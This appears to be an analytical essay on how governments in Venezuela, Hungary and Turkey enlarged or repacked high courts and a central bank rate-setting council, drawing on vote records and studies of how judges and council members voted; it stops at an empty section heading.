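The tribunal stayed at thirty-two seats for more than seventeen years, during which the government protected its majority by timing vacancies. The International Commission of Jurists' *The new Supreme Tribunal appointment process* describes how the governments of Chávez in 2010 and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, in 2015 pushed justices into retirement and appointed new ones so that a future Assembly could not influence the tribunal's membership.

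The 2015 appointments came late in the year, around an election in which the opposition won a large majority in the Assembly. The new legislators wanted to undo the appointments. Brewer-Carías (2016) recounts in *El juez constitucional en Venezuela contra la representación popular* that the Constitutional Chamber took away the Assembly's power to revoke its own unconstitutional acts, including the appointment of justices. According to the International Commission of Jurists, the tribunal went on to nullify the Assembly's constitutional powers completely. The American simulations of tit-for-tat enlargement assume that a party that wins an election can add seats of its own. In Venezuela the opposition won the election but could not add seats, because the tribunal blocked the Assembly from acting.

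In January 2022 the Assembly, which Maduro's party again controlled, cut the tribunal to twenty justices, saying that a smaller court would be more efficient. Reuters reported that the Assembly then named all twenty members after several weeks of unexplained delay. The smaller tribunal was no more independent. In August 2024 it ratified Maduro's disputed re-election, which the European Union and several Latin American governments refused to accept as legitimate.

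In May 2026, under an interim government, the Assembly restored the tribunal to thirty-two seats to speed up proceedings. Efficiency had also been the reason given for shrinking it little more than four years earlier. The twelve restored seats, eight retirements, one resignation and three justices on leave for government posts created twenty-four vacancies. The International Commission of Jurists called on the authorities to stop changing the number of justices arbitrarily.

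On 12 August the interim government and a faction of the opposition superseded that round of appointments by agreeing to replace the entire tribunal. JURIST's *Venezuela National Assembly expands judicial nominations committee* (2026) reports that the Assembly then voted unanimously to expand the committee that vets candidates from twenty-one members to twenty-three. Universities, bar associations and other civil society groups received twelve of those seats, a majority, and legislators hold the other eleven. Both sides had agreed to the new process in advance, which was not true of the 2004 enlargement or the 2022 cut.

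It is too early to know whether the new process will produce an independent court. Elia (2026) reports in *La ONU alerta de sesgos al renovar el Supremo de Venezuela* that there are 1,066 applicants and that the UN has warned of bias in the selection. Elia counts seventeen sitting justices seeking to stay, while Montero, in *80% de los jueces del Supremo venezolano, afines al chavismo, se postulan*, counts sixteen of the current twenty, including the tribunal's president. The public can object to candidates until 5 December 2026, according to Eljuri (2026) in *Publican lista de candidatos a altos cargos del TSJ*.

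## Enlargement by a constitutional majority: Hungary's Constitutional Court

Hungary's governing alliance, made up of Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and the smaller Christian Democrats, won two thirds of the seats in parliament in the 2010 election. It could therefore meet any two-thirds requirement without other parties' votes, whereas Venezuela's governing coalition had only a slim majority and had to find a way around such a rule. In 2011 the alliance raised the number of judges on the Constitutional Court from eleven to fifteen.

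Hungary created its Constitutional Court in 1989, as communist rule was ending. The court could annul any law it found unconstitutional, and anyone could ask it to review a law, even without a personal interest in the matter. Szente (2016), in *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, regards the court as the strongest check on the executive over the next two decades.

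### Why two thirds gave no protection

Before 2010, a candidate for the court needed the approval of a nominating committee and then the votes of two thirds of all members of parliament. Each party group had one seat on the committee, whatever its size, so the government and the opposition had to agree on every name, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* explains. Most judges were still one side's candidates, but the other side could veto them, and Szente argues that this veto kept out unqualified or extreme candidates.

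In June 2010 the alliance amended the constitution so that each party's share of the committee matched its share of parliament. This let the alliance nominate judges alone, and it already had enough votes to elect them.

The constitution also fixed the number of judges, whereas in Venezuela a statute had set the tribunal's size. An ordinary Hungarian majority therefore could not have added seats. But two thirds of parliament could both amend the constitution and elect judges, so a party with that majority could create new seats and fill them. The two-thirds requirement forced the parties to bargain only as long as none of them had two thirds. Szente points out that the alliance owed its two thirds to a disproportionate electoral system, so it did not need the support of two thirds of the voters.

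The alliance changed only the nominating committee in 2010, though accounts of the packing often put all of it in that year. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Hungary's Government Has Taken Control of the Constitutional Court* puts the increase from eleven to fifteen judges in 2011. Parliament enlarged the court in time to elect five judges that June, and they took office on 1 September.

By then parliament had also adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, which would take effect in January 2012. The alliance could have waited for it but amended the old constitution instead. Szente thinks the alliance hurried because the old court could otherwise have ruled on several contentious matters and elected its own president for another three years. The alliance had also given parliament the power to choose the court's president.

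The official reason for the extra judges was workload. The Fundamental Law would let individuals bring constitutional complaints, and the government expected many. This was a better argument than the one in Venezuela, because the court really was getting a new task. However, the alliance also abolished the rule that let anyone challenge a law, which would have reduced the workload. And although a growing caseload could justify four more judges, it did not justify excluding the opposition from choosing them.

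The alliance chose several people from its own ranks. István Stumpf had been a minister in Orbán's first government and was advising him shortly before the nomination. Three other new judges had been members of parliament for the governing parties, and two of them gave up their seats to join the court. Ministers and party leaders had to wait four years before they could join, but ordinary members of parliament did not.

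### Seat by seat

The table shows how many of the court's judges the alliance had chosen at each date. The last column shows how the court would have split if the alliance had filled the same vacancies without adding the four seats.

| Date | Change | Alliance's judges | Earlier judges | Division with eleven seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Two of the eleven seats are empty | 0 | 9 | 0 to 9 |
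| From 23 July 2010 | Stumpf and Mihály Bihari fill them | 2 | 9 | 2 to 9 |
| October 2010 | László Trócsányi leaves | 2 | 8 | 2 to 8 |
| 1 September 2011 | Five judges take office | 7 | 8 | 3 to 8 |
| April 2013 | László Salamon and Imre Juhász have replaced Bihari and András Holló | 8 | 7 | 4 to 7 |
| November 2014 | Three more judges have replaced three earlier ones | 11 | 4 | 7 to 4 |

One of the five judges who joined in September 2011 filled the seat Trócsányi had left, so only four took seats created by the enlargement. Of the alliance's eleven judges in November 2014, seven had filled ordinary vacancies.

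The alliance's judges first outnumbered the others in April 2013, nearly three years after the change to the nominating committee. If the court had stayed at eleven seats, they would not have had a majority until autumn 2014, about a year and a half later.

At first, the four new seats left the alliance with seven of fifteen judges, one short of a majority. Starting from three of eleven, it would have needed six new seats to win votes by simple majority (11 − 6 + 1). It may have been counting on three of the earlier judges, Barnabás Lenkovics, Elemér Balogh and Péter Kovács, whom parties of the right had nominated under the old rules. If every judge had voted with the side that nominated them, the alliance would have had ten votes of fifteen from the first day.

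### Twenty-three rulings

The court did not vote that way. In 2015 three Hungarian organisations, the Eötvös Károly Institute, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, published a study of twenty-three important rulings from September 2011 to September 2014. The cases concerned the structure of the state, elections, the media, property and human rights. For each case, they worked out what the government probably wanted, usually for the court to uphold a law, and checked whether the court had ruled in its favour.

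The government lost all ten of the cases the court decided before April 2013, when the alliance's judges became the majority. It won ten of the thirteen decided afterward. If the ten wins had been distributed at random among the twenty-three cases, the chance of all of them coming after April 2013 would have been about 1 in 4,000.

Six of the eight judges in the study sided with the government in more than 80 per cent of their cases. István Balsai did so in all eighteen rulings that the researchers could classify, and Juhász in all twelve. Stumpf, the former minister, did so in only seven of twenty-two. Four of the six had joined the court in 2011 and usually took the government's side even while in the minority. They often wrote dissents before April 2013 but seldom did afterwards, because by then the court was deciding as they wished.

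The government came closest to winning an early case in 2012, when the court struck down a law that lowered the retirement age of ordinary judges. Seven of the fifteen judges published dissents. Six were the alliance's own choices, and the seventh was Lenkovics. The alliance's remaining judge, Bihari, did not dissent, and if he had, the law would probably have survived. He had first joined the court in 1999 as a Socialist nominee, so the alliance perhaps had less reason to expect loyalty from him than from its other choices.

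The dissents also give a rough estimate of how much the four added seats mattered. None of the five judges who arrived in 2011 dissented from any of the ten rulings that the government won. If four of them had not been on the court, and everyone else had voted the same way, three of the ten results would have changed. Those three concerned the free speech of members of parliament, restrictions on election posters and the way Budapest elects its municipal government. A governing party that wants to stay in power might well care more about these than about slot machines or tobacco shops, the subjects of two of the other rulings.

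In the other seven government victories, at most four judges published a dissent. So at least three of the seven earlier judges either supported the ruling or disagreed without publishing a dissent. The Court keeps its votes secret, and judges in the minority don't have to publish a dissent, so the real margins may have been narrower. The estimate also assumes that all fifteen judges took part each time.

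A change in the majority from seven judges to eight therefore can't explain the whole swing from no government victories in ten cases to ten in thirteen. Part of the explanation is that the law had changed, so a judge who had ruled against the government in 2012 could rule for it in May 2013 without changing their mind. In March 2013, a month before its judges became the majority, the alliance passed the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law, which wrote into the constitution several measures that the court had rejected, including a narrow definition of the family and the power to punish people for sleeping rough. The amendment also limited the court's review of constitutional amendments to questions of procedure.

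The alliance had started to cut the court's powers earlier, after the court annulled a retroactive tax of 98 per cent on large severance payments. From then on, the court could review tax and budget laws only for violations of a few listed rights. Some cases that the government might have lost are therefore missing from the study.

The choice of cases is another weakness. The researchers were critics of the government who expected to find loyal judges, and they picked the cases and decided what the government wanted in each. The cases before and after April 2013 also differ in subject. Another selection might show a smaller contrast, though only a very different one would remove it.

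### Judges and the parties that nominated them

Szente avoided much of the selection problem by setting a rule in advance. The study covers all thirty-seven decisions from mid-2010 to 2014 in which the full court reviewed a law or other legal act of the new parliamentary majority and at least one judge dissented. Szente scored each judge's position as 1 if it favoured the government and 0 if it favoured the opposition, and averaged the scores.

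| Judges | Who nominated them | Share of positions for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Balsai, Pokol, Salamon, Szívós, Dienes-Oehm, Juhász | Alliance, after 2010 | 82–97% |
| Szalay | Alliance, after 2010 | 73% |
| Stumpf | Alliance, after 2010 | 45% |
| Bihari | Alliance, after 2010 | 25% |
| Lenkovics | Right, under the old rules | 78% |
| Balogh, Kovács | Right, under the old rules | 43%, 36% |
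| Paczolay | Both sides | 43% |
| Holló, Kiss, Lévay, Bragyova | Left, under the old rules | 3–22% |

Excluding Bihari, the judges whom the alliance chose alone supported the government 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 53 per cent for the three whom the right had nominated under the old committee. Three judges are a very small sample, but the gap fits Szente's view of what the opposition's veto had done, since the right got much more dependable supporters once it no longer needed the left's agreement.

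Adding up the judges' individual rates gives a rough estimate of the votes the government could expect in a divided case. It could expect about 7.6 of fifteen from September 2011, almost an even split, and about 8.9 from April 2013. Without the four added seats, the figure after April 2013 would have been about 5.4 of eleven, just under half. So the enlargement seems to have turned an evenly balanced court into one with a modest but usable majority for the government. These sums assume that each judge's rate was constant, but Stumpf, at least, moved towards the government's side after his first two years.

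Szente's results hardly change if they include unanimous rulings, which might make the judges look less partisan. There were only nine in the period, and for Balsai, the most loyal judge, the rate rises from 96.6 to 97.1 per cent. Szente also considers whether the judges were following legal philosophies that happened to match a party's programme. He finds no consistent method of interpretation in their opinions, and the same judges voted together on churches, the press, elections and the courts.

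A harder objection is that the judges nominated by the left may simply have been defending the constitution against a government that was dismantling it, since European institutions had also criticized many of the laws these judges opposed. Szente accepts that this may be partly true but doubts that it explains such a close match with the parties' positions. The scores can't settle the question, because a judge who opposes a law gets a zero whether the reason is that the law is bad or that the other party passed it.

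The judges' reasons matter less to a government that wants to win votes on the court. András Bragyova sided with the government in about one case in thirty-six and Balsai in about twenty-nine of thirty, so a party leader could have predicted either judge's vote without knowing his motive. However, Szente's study and the one by the three organisations cover many of the same rulings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had examined separate sets of cases.

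### A new majority and an age limit

A party with a two-thirds majority in parliament can override a constitutional court by amending the constitution, as the alliance did in March 2013. Loyal judges are still useful because they can stay in office after the party loses that majority. The alliance lengthened judges' terms from nine years to twelve from January 2012. In December 2013 it abolished the age limit of 70, so the older judges it had chosen could serve their full terms.

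Orbán governed for sixteen years, then lost the 2026 election to Péter Magyar, whose party, Tisza, won its own constitutional majority (Jaraczewski, 2026, *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*). By then, all fifteen of the court's judges had joined while Orbán was in office.

On 13 July 2026 parliament passed the seventeenth amendment to the Fundamental Law. Article 24, as amended by the Országgyűlés' *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhetedik módosítása* (2026), still gives the court fifteen members, elected by two thirds of parliament. New judges will serve nine years instead of twelve, and the judges rather than parliament will choose the court's president. The amendment also restored the age limit of 70 and applied it to sitting judges.

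Four judges were already over the limit and lost their seats on 1 September. They were Mária Haszonicsné Ádám, Miklós Juhász, Zoltán Lomnici and the court's president, Péter Polt, a former chief prosecutor.

Csaba Hende, a former Fidesz defence minister, had already left the court in July because the amendment indirectly disqualified him. It barred anyone who had served twelve years in parliament from standing again, and Hende had been a member from 2002 to 2025. Windisch (2026) explains in *Hende Csaba sem maradhat tovább alkotmánybíró* that an older provision of the law on the Constitutional Court removes any judge who can no longer stand for parliament. Current members of parliament kept their seats until the next election, but Hende had no grace period.

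The government argued that it was restoring a rule that had applied from the court's creation until 2013, and that the previous majority had abolished the age limit to save judges it had elected on its own. Fidesz saw the change as an attack on the court, and Gergely Gulyás, one of its leading politicians, spoke of a "beheading". Gondola's *Lejárt négy alkotmánybíró megbízatása kedden* (2026) reports that Fidesz and the Christian Democrats challenged the age limit before the court, which rejected the petition without examining its substance, mainly for lack of jurisdiction. The alliance's own Fourth Amendment had confined the court to procedural questions in such cases.

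Both sides have a point. An age limit of 70 is an ordinary rule, and Hungary had previously had one for more than twenty years. But when the new majority applied the limit to sitting judges, it knew exactly whom it would remove. Jaraczewski of Democracy Reporting International supports the aim of undoing Orbán's system but worries that Magyar may damage the rule of law while trying to restore it.

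Parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a law professor, to Hende's seat on 27 July by 138 votes to 6, according to Népszava's *Sonnevend Pált megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság tagjának* (2026). On 15 September it elected five more judges, all Tisza candidates, each by 137 votes to 6. infoGyőr (2026) reports that Fidesz and the Christian Democrats boycotted the process as illegitimate and walked out before the vote. A smaller party, Mi Hazánk, proposed five candidates, but the parliamentary committee that heard them supported none. Tisza could choose judges alone, as the alliance had in 2011, because the amendment had not restored the old nominating committee, which had one seat per party.

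The fifth of the September judges was for the seat of Ágnes Czine, the vice-president, whose twelve-year term was due to end in mid-November. On 2 November the judges elected Sonnevend president of the court, as infoGyőr's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság új elnöke* (2026) reports. If Czine left on schedule, the court in early December 2026 consists of these fifteen people:

| Chosen by the 2026 majority (6) | Already on the court (9) |
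|---|---|
| Pál Sonnevend (president), Nóra Chronowski, András György Kovács, Miklós Ligeti, Árpád Gábor Orosz, Zsolt Szomora | Tünde Handó, Attila Horváth, Ildikó Hörcherné Marosi, Ákos Kozma, Zoltán Márki, András Patyi, Balázs Schanda, Marcel Szabó, Réka Varga |

Without the amendment, Tisza would have had only Czine's seat to fill. It would then have needed fourteen new seats to get a majority by enlargement, with fifteen votes of twenty-nine. Removing a judge and filling the seat shifts the balance more than adding a seat does, because the party gains a vote and the other side loses one. Five removals took Tisza from one judge to six, two short of a majority. Adding four seats would now give it ten of nineteen, and it has the votes in parliament to create them.

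The six new judges can already prevent the court from sitting if they all stay away. At least two thirds of the judges in office must be present (Kovács, 2026, *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*), which means ten of fifteen, and there are only nine earlier judges. Nothing suggests that the new judges intend to stay away. Most are academics or senior judges rather than politicians, and Chronowski told parliament at her hearing that she would regard striking down a law as a sign of success. They have not been in office long enough for anyone to measure their votes as Szente measured those of their predecessors.

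Domány (2026), in *Nem csak négyen kényszerülnek távozni az Alkotmánybíróságból*, worked out from the judges' dates of birth that the age limit will remove only one more of the nine, Márki, who turns 70 in 2030. The other eight can finish their twelve-year terms. But the amendment's preamble also announces an entirely new constitution after public consultation, and that constitution will have to set the number of judges again.

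## Enlargement of a rate-setting body: Hungary's Monetary Council

In December 2011, a few months after enlarging the Constitutional Court, Hungary's governing alliance added two seats to the Monetary Council, the committee that sets the country's interest rates. It did not fill them until March 2013. By then, four members it had appointed to ordinary vacancies had been outvoting the governor for seven months.

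The Monetary Council is the highest decision-making body of Hungary's central bank, Magyar Nemzeti Bank. It sets the base rate, a benchmark for what banks charge borrowers and pay savers. A high base rate holds down inflation but makes borrowing more expensive for firms, households and the state, so governments often want a lower one than central bankers do. The governor chairs the council, which also includes the deputy governors and outside members who vote on rates but do not run the bank. Decisions need a simple majority of the members present, and the governor breaks ties.

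### The Socialist enlargement of 2005

The alliance's opponents had enlarged the same council six years earlier. GlobalCapital's *Hungarian MPs propose changes in central bank law* describes an early version of the plan, proposed by three members of parliament from the Socialist-led coalition. It would have enlarged the council from between seven and nine members to between nine and eleven. The prime minister would have nominated five members and been able to veto the governor's four nominees.

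Parliament passed a law that let the Socialist prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, add up to four members to the council, according to Portfolio's *Hungary Parliament approves new Monetary Council member Bánfi*. A parliamentary committee backed one of his nominees, Tamás Bánfi, by fifteen votes to thirteen. In *Governor disagrees with the appointment of new members to the Council*, the governor, Járai (2005), protested that no prime minister since the end of communism had nominated members whom the governor did not approve, and called it "a very bad pattern for the periods to come". Hungary's president reviewed the nominations and found them lawful, according to Central Banking's *Hungary's new Monetary Council members appointed*.

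The council grew to thirteen members. In November 2006 it kept the base rate at 8 per cent by seven votes to five, although Járai wanted to raise it. Euromoney's *NBH governor Jarai* adds that the absent member usually favoured higher rates, so the margin across the full council was effectively seven to six. If all four members who joined in 2005 voted with the majority, the council would have raised the rate without them, by five votes to three.

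But the prime minister's choices may not have voted as a disciplined bloc. Alexander Jung and Gergely Kiss studied the council's votes from 2005 to 2010 and found that differences in members' preferences were random, according to Central Banking's *National Bank of Hungary studies voting by MPC members*.

In 2007, the year Járai's term ended, parliament reduced the council to between five and seven members. It shrank slowly as terms ran out. Portfolio's *Two policymakers support 100-bp rate cut at January MPC meeting* (2009) reports that nine members still voted in January 2009. By early 2011 the council consisted of Governor András Simor, two deputies and four outside members. Magyar Nemzeti Bank lists 1 March 2005 as the starting date for the four outside members, so their six-year terms ended together, and the next government had four of the seven seats to fill.

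### Four vacancies and a new appointment rule

Under the existing rule, the bank nominated two of the four outside members and the prime minister the other two, according to XpatLoop's *Fidesz To Change Central Bank Act In Hungary* (2010). The alliance would therefore have controlled only two of the seven votes, too few to win without persuading other members. Late in 2010 it proposed that parliament choose all four outside members.

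The European Central Bank (ECB), which has a right to comment on such laws, objected in its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 December 2010* (2010). Central Banking's *ECB blasts Budapest again* reports that the ECB condemned giving parliament the power to hire and fire most of the council. The alliance passed the rule anyway. In March 2011 the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, hinted at legal action. Goldman Sachs analysts quoted in Diplomacy & Trade's *Trichet legal threat will not stop central bank reshuffle* (2011) expected the appointments to go ahead. They said that a court case could take two years and that the new members would probably keep their seats even if Hungary lost.

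Parliament filled the four seats that month. It chose Andrea Bártfai-Mager and Ferenc Gerhardt, both economists formerly at the central bank, according to Central Banking's *Hungary names two external members to MPC*. The other two were János Cinkotai, an adviser to the bank, and György Kocziszky, a professor at the University of Miskolc, as Central Banking's *Hungary selects final two external rate-setters* reports. None was obviously unqualified. From April 2011, when Kocziszky took up his post, members the alliance had chosen held four of the seven seats.

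### Room for two more

At the end of the year, the alliance passed a separate law, the Hungarian Parliament's *Act CCVIII of 2011 on the Magyar Nemzeti Bank* (2011), which raised the council's maximum size from seven members to nine and allowed a third deputy governor. The president would appoint the governor and deputies on the prime minister's recommendation, and parliament would elect the outside members for six years.

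The Act also moved power from the governor to the council. Until then the governor had run the bank and carried out the council's decisions. Now the council could decide what each deputy was responsible for and could choose to carry out its decisions itself (Gárdos 2012). The four outside members already had enough votes to set interest rates, and the change gave them a say in the bank's management too.

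Parliament passed the Act on 30 December, although the European Commission had asked it to withdraw the bill, according to Diplomacy & Trade's *Hungarian Parliament passes controversial Central Bank Act* (2011). The ECB had issued opinions on the bill on 14 and 22 December. In a statement on the second, the ECB (2011) said that Hungary was adding members without due regard to the central bank's needs, at a time when the council's membership was constantly changing. It worried that someone could use the new seats to influence the council's decisions. It also complained of three major revisions of the central bank law in eighteen months. In the *2011 Article IV Report Hungary* (2012), International Monetary Fund staff expressed "serious concerns" about the content of the governance changes and the way Hungary was making them.

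Magyar Nemzeti Bank's objections were more practical. In comments on a later amendment, it noted that parliament had settled on five to seven members in 2007 because research and foreign experience suggested this was the best size for a country like Hungary. It argued that a third deputy would be an unnecessary expense, since two had managed the work since then. It also asked that outside members' terms end at different times and that the governor have a right to comment on candidates.

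The best argument for a third deputy was that the bank had new work, because the Act let it issue decrees to prevent risks to the whole financial system, such as an excessive outflow of credit. The bank replied that this work did not require another deputy. It would also hardly explain an extra outside member. The government's quarrel with the bank over interest rates is a more likely motive. Gárdos notes that the government regularly criticised the bank's policy and that Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had attacked Simor personally.

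### What the government gave back in 2012

Hungary wanted a financial safety net from the European Union and the IMF, and both refused to start talks until it dealt with the complaints about the central bank. In *The Government is committed to resolve all issues raised*, the Hungarian Government gave this as its reason for amending the Act. The amendment took effect on 14 July 2012.

The amendment met several of the objections. As amended, the Hungarian Parliament's *Act CCVIII of 2011 on the Magyar Nemzeti Bank* (2012) limits the council to strategic decisions on the bank's main tasks and no longer lets it divide up the deputies' work. It permits dismissal only on the grounds in the statute that governs Europe's central banks. The amendment also ended the right of a minister or other government representative to attend council meetings without a vote. But it kept the nine seats and the third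 deputy, and it did not give the bank staggered terms or a say on candidates.

The amendment also required the outside members to outnumber the governor and deputies, but by less than two to one. With a governor and two deputies, parliament can therefore elect four or five outside members. With three deputies, it must elect exactly five, because the council is limited to nine members. A full council therefore has seven, eight or nine members, so the minimum of five members in the same article has no practical effect.

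This rule stopped the government from adding a third deputy without also adding a fifth outside member. It also guaranteed that the members parliament elects would have a majority on a full council. As of July 2012, the alliance had elected all of those members.

### The votes on interest rates

The outside members may have affected a decision as early as January 2012, when the council left the base rate at 7 per cent although markets had expected a rise. Gárdos says observers widely attributed this to the outside members' resistance. But they did not yet reliably vote together. Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *Minutes of the Monetary Council Meeting 24 July 2012* (2012) show Cinkotai and Kocziszky voting for a cut while Bártfai-Mager and Gerhardt sided with Simor and the deputies, so the council held the rate by five votes to two.

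A month later all four outside members voted for a cut, and Simor and his deputies, Ferenc Karvalits and Júlia Király, voted against it, according to the named votes in Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *Minutes of the Monetary Council Meeting 28 August 2012* (2012). Central Banking's *Outgoing Hungarian governor fighting a losing battle on monetary council* reports that the same four then outvoted the same three at every meeting until the end of the year.

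| Meeting | Decision | Vote | Outside members for a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2012 | Hold at 7.00% | 5–2 | 2 of 4 |
| 28 August 2012 | Cut to 6.75% | 4–3 | 4 of 4 |
| 25 September 2012 | Cut to 6.50% | 4–3 | 4 of 4 |
| 30 October 2012 | Cut to 6.25% | 4–3 | 4 of 4 |
| 27 November 2012 | Cut to 6.00% | 4–3 | 4 of 4 |
| 18 December 2012 | Cut to 5.75% | 4–3 | 4 of 4 |
| 26 February 2013 | Cut to 5.25% | 4–3 | 4 of 4 |
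| 26 March 2013 | Cut to 5.00% | 7–2 | 5 of 5 |
| 23 April 2013 | Cut to 4.75% | 5–0 | 5 of 5 |

The council still had seven members at the February meeting, when it divided the same way (Magyar Nemzeti Bank, 2013), so the extra seats did not affect any of these 4–3 votes. The government won the votes because it had filled four vacancies under a new appointment rule. Under the old rule, each motion would have failed 5–2 if the prime minister's two nominees had voted for a cut and the bank's two had voted with the governor.

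The votes alone don't prove that the outside members were following the government's wishes, because they had respectable reasons to cut rates. Hungary was in recession, with output 1.2 per cent lower than a year before, and the ECB had lowered its own rates. In September, the majority argued that demand was too weak for temporary price shocks to turn into lasting inflation, while Simor's side answered that cheaper credit could not solve the economy's structural problems (Magyar Nemzeti Bank, 2012). By October, according to the minutes, Simor's side was also warning that analysts' inflation forecasts were rising (Magyar Nemzeti Bank, 2012).

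At the time, more economists supported the governor's side. Inflation was 5.8 per cent in July 2012, against a target of 3 per cent, and sixteen of the nineteen economists in a Reuters poll expected no cut in August. But inflation had fallen below the target by February 2013, so the majority may simply have judged the economy more accurately.

Still, the members split exactly by who had appointed them. If the four who most favoured lower rates had been a random four of the seven, the chance that they would be the four the alliance had chosen is one in 35. But those four were also the outside members, and the other three were the bank's executives, who may well have seen inflation differently because of their jobs. As with the judges of the Constitutional Court, the government cared more about the outside members' votes than their motives.

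### The extra seats arrive

The alliance filled the two new seats in March 2013, the month Simor's term ended. György Matolcsy, the economy minister, became governor. Ádám Balog became the third deputy and Gyula Pleschinger the fifth outside member, which satisfied the balance rule.

All nine members attended the meeting on 26 March. The Hungarian minutes from Magyar Nemzeti Bank (2013) show seven votes for a cut, with only Karvalits and Király against. The motion would have passed five to two without Balog and Pleschinger. Matolcsy's vote wasn't necessary either, since the four members from 2011 could still have outvoted the two deputies and a hostile governor.

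Diplomacy & Trade's *Central bank deputy governor resigns in protest* (2013) reports that Király resigned in April in protest at the changes. Minutes from Magyar Nemzeti Bank (2013) show that only the five outside members attended that month's meeting, where they cut the rate unanimously. A quorum is more than half of the council's members, and five of nine is just enough, so the members elected by parliament could set interest rates without the governor or any of the deputies. The enlargement did not create that power, because four of seven would also have been a quorum.

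The added seats did not decide either of these votes and were unlikely to decide later ones. By February 2014, Reuters was reporting that the government had "stacked" the central bank with its supporters. No bloc of incumbents was left to outvote, so the two spare votes were useful mainly as protection for the government against a defection.

### Why a fixed number would not have helped

If Hungary's constitution had fixed the council at seven members, the alliance would have won the same votes on the same dates. It started with no allies among the seven, so it would have needed eight new seats to win by enlargement alone, but replacing four members was enough. It did not have to dismiss anybody, so stronger protection against removal would have made no difference.

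The staggered terms the bank requested were the more useful safeguard. If the four outside terms had ended eighteen months apart, starting in March 2011, the alliance would have had one of the seven votes in August 2012. By the end of March 2013 it would have had three, counting the new governor, which was one short of a majority. The two extra seats would then have mattered, because they would have given it five votes of nine.

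The Constitutional Court comes close to this imagined case. Its vacancies arose a few at a time, and the four added seats gave the alliance a majority about a year and a half sooner than vacancies alone would have. On the Monetary Council, the vacancies all came at once. Fixing the number of members is therefore most valuable where terms are long and end at different times, because an impatient government gains more by adding seats. It is much less valuable where one government can fill half the body in a month.

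### The council in 2026

The law still appears to allow the council between five and nine members, and the council has been using all nine seats. In 2025 the governor, Mihály Varga, had three deputies on it, according to Racz's *New MNB vice governor and Monetary Council member proposed by PM Orbán* (2025). With these four members, the balance rule requires exactly five outside members. The council no longer splits in public over every decision. In January 2026 it voted unanimously to keep the base rate at 6.5 per cent, according to XpatLoop's *NBH Minutes Revealed* (2026).

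Parliament elects the outside members for six years, evidently by an ordinary majority. Daily News Hungary's *Parliament elects Kocziszky, Parragh to rate-setting council* reports that in 2017 parliament elected Kocziszky for a second term, along with Bianka Parragh, by 110 votes to 35 with 21 abstentions, just under two thirds of the votes cast. Under the 2012 text, only a two-thirds majority can change the council's size. A government with a bare majority therefore cannot add a tenth seat, but it can fill five of the nine by itself if it stays in office long enough.

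Since the 2026 election, Tisza has had the two-thirds majority needed to change the council's size. If it doesn't change the law, it will have to wait for vacancies. Éva Búza and Zoltán Kovács, the two outside members parliament elected in March 2023, have terms that run until 2029. Budapest Business Journal's *Lawmakers Pick Central Bank Policymakers* reports that they replaced Parragh and Kocziszky, whose terms had ended within about a week of each other.

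## Enlargement by referendum: Turkey, 2010

In 2010, Turkey's governing Justice and Development Party (AKP), under Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, enlarged two judicial bodies, but it needed the voters' consent to do so. The constitution fixed the size of both bodies, so the AKP could not enlarge them with an ordinary law, as Venezuela had. It also lacked the two-thirds majority in parliament that Hungary's governing alliance had, but its three-fifths majority was enough to put a constitutional amendment to a referendum.

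On 12 September 2010, 58 per cent of voters approved a package of twenty-six amendments. The Constitutional Court grew from eleven regular members to seventeen, and the council that appoints and promotes judges grew from seven to twenty-two.

### Why the two bodies mattered

The Constitutional Court can annul laws and ban political parties. Şener (2018), in *The Impact of the Compositional Change on the Decisions*, describes two rulings that made it a target. In 2007 it cancelled the parliamentary vote that was about to make the AKP's Abdullah Gül president, and in 2008 it struck down an amendment allowing headscarves in universities. The court also considered closing the AKP that year, but decided against it in July.

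The High Council of Judges and Prosecutors (HSYK, from its Turkish initials) appoints, promotes and disciplines Turkey's judges and prosecutors. It also fills seats on the two highest ordinary courts. These are the Court of Cassation, the final court of appeal in civil and criminal cases, and the Council of State, which hears disputes with public authorities.

Before 2010 those two courts also supplied five of the council's seven regular members, by nominating candidates for the president to appoint. Senior judges therefore largely chose the council that selected them. The other two members were the justice minister and the ministry's undersecretary.

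Both sides had particular cases in mind. Varol (2010) pointed out in *Turkey's New Majoritarian Difficulty* that the Court of Cassation would probably hear the appeal in the Ergenekon case, in which prosecutors accused former generals, professors and journalists of plotting to overthrow the government. The government's supporters complained that the council had punished prosecutors for pursuing sensitive cases, a concern the European Commission shared.

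### Six votes to spare

An amendment needed 367 of parliament's 550 votes to pass without a referendum and 330 to go to one. On 7 May 2010 the package got 336 (Bölme and Özhan, *Constitutional Referendum in Turkey*, 2010). Parliament also voted on each article separately, and an article that would have made it harder to ban political parties got fewer than 330 votes and was dropped from the package.

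Voters, by contrast, had one vote on the whole package, which also expanded privacy rights, limited military courts and allowed the leaders of the 1980 coup to be prosecuted. Someone who wanted civilians out of military courts had to accept the new judicial seats as well. Aslı Bâli, writing for MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, conceded that the objection to a single vote had some merit. But Bâli thought the judicial changes might have passed on their own, because many voters regarded the judiciary as undemocratic. Nobody can check this, because there was no separate vote on those changes.

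Before the referendum, opposition parties asked the Constitutional Court to annul the package. This gave the sitting judges a chance to block the enlargement of their own court, but on 7 July they let the enlargement proceed. Bianet's *Constitutional Court Partially Annulled Reform Package* reports that they removed two details, over the objections of four members who thought the court should not review the substance at all. One change limited the president to choosing council members from among law academics and lawyers.

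The court's other change was to strike out the package's rule that each voter could support only one candidate in the elections for the council and for court nominees. Voters could then support as many candidates as there were seats.

Suppose the judges filling seven seats are split into three groups of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. If each judge has one vote and each group spreads its votes sensibly, the groups win three, two and two seats. If each judge has seven votes, the largest group can put up seven candidates and win every seat. The court's ruling therefore gave a great advantage to whichever group was largest and best organised.

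### Two open seats on the court

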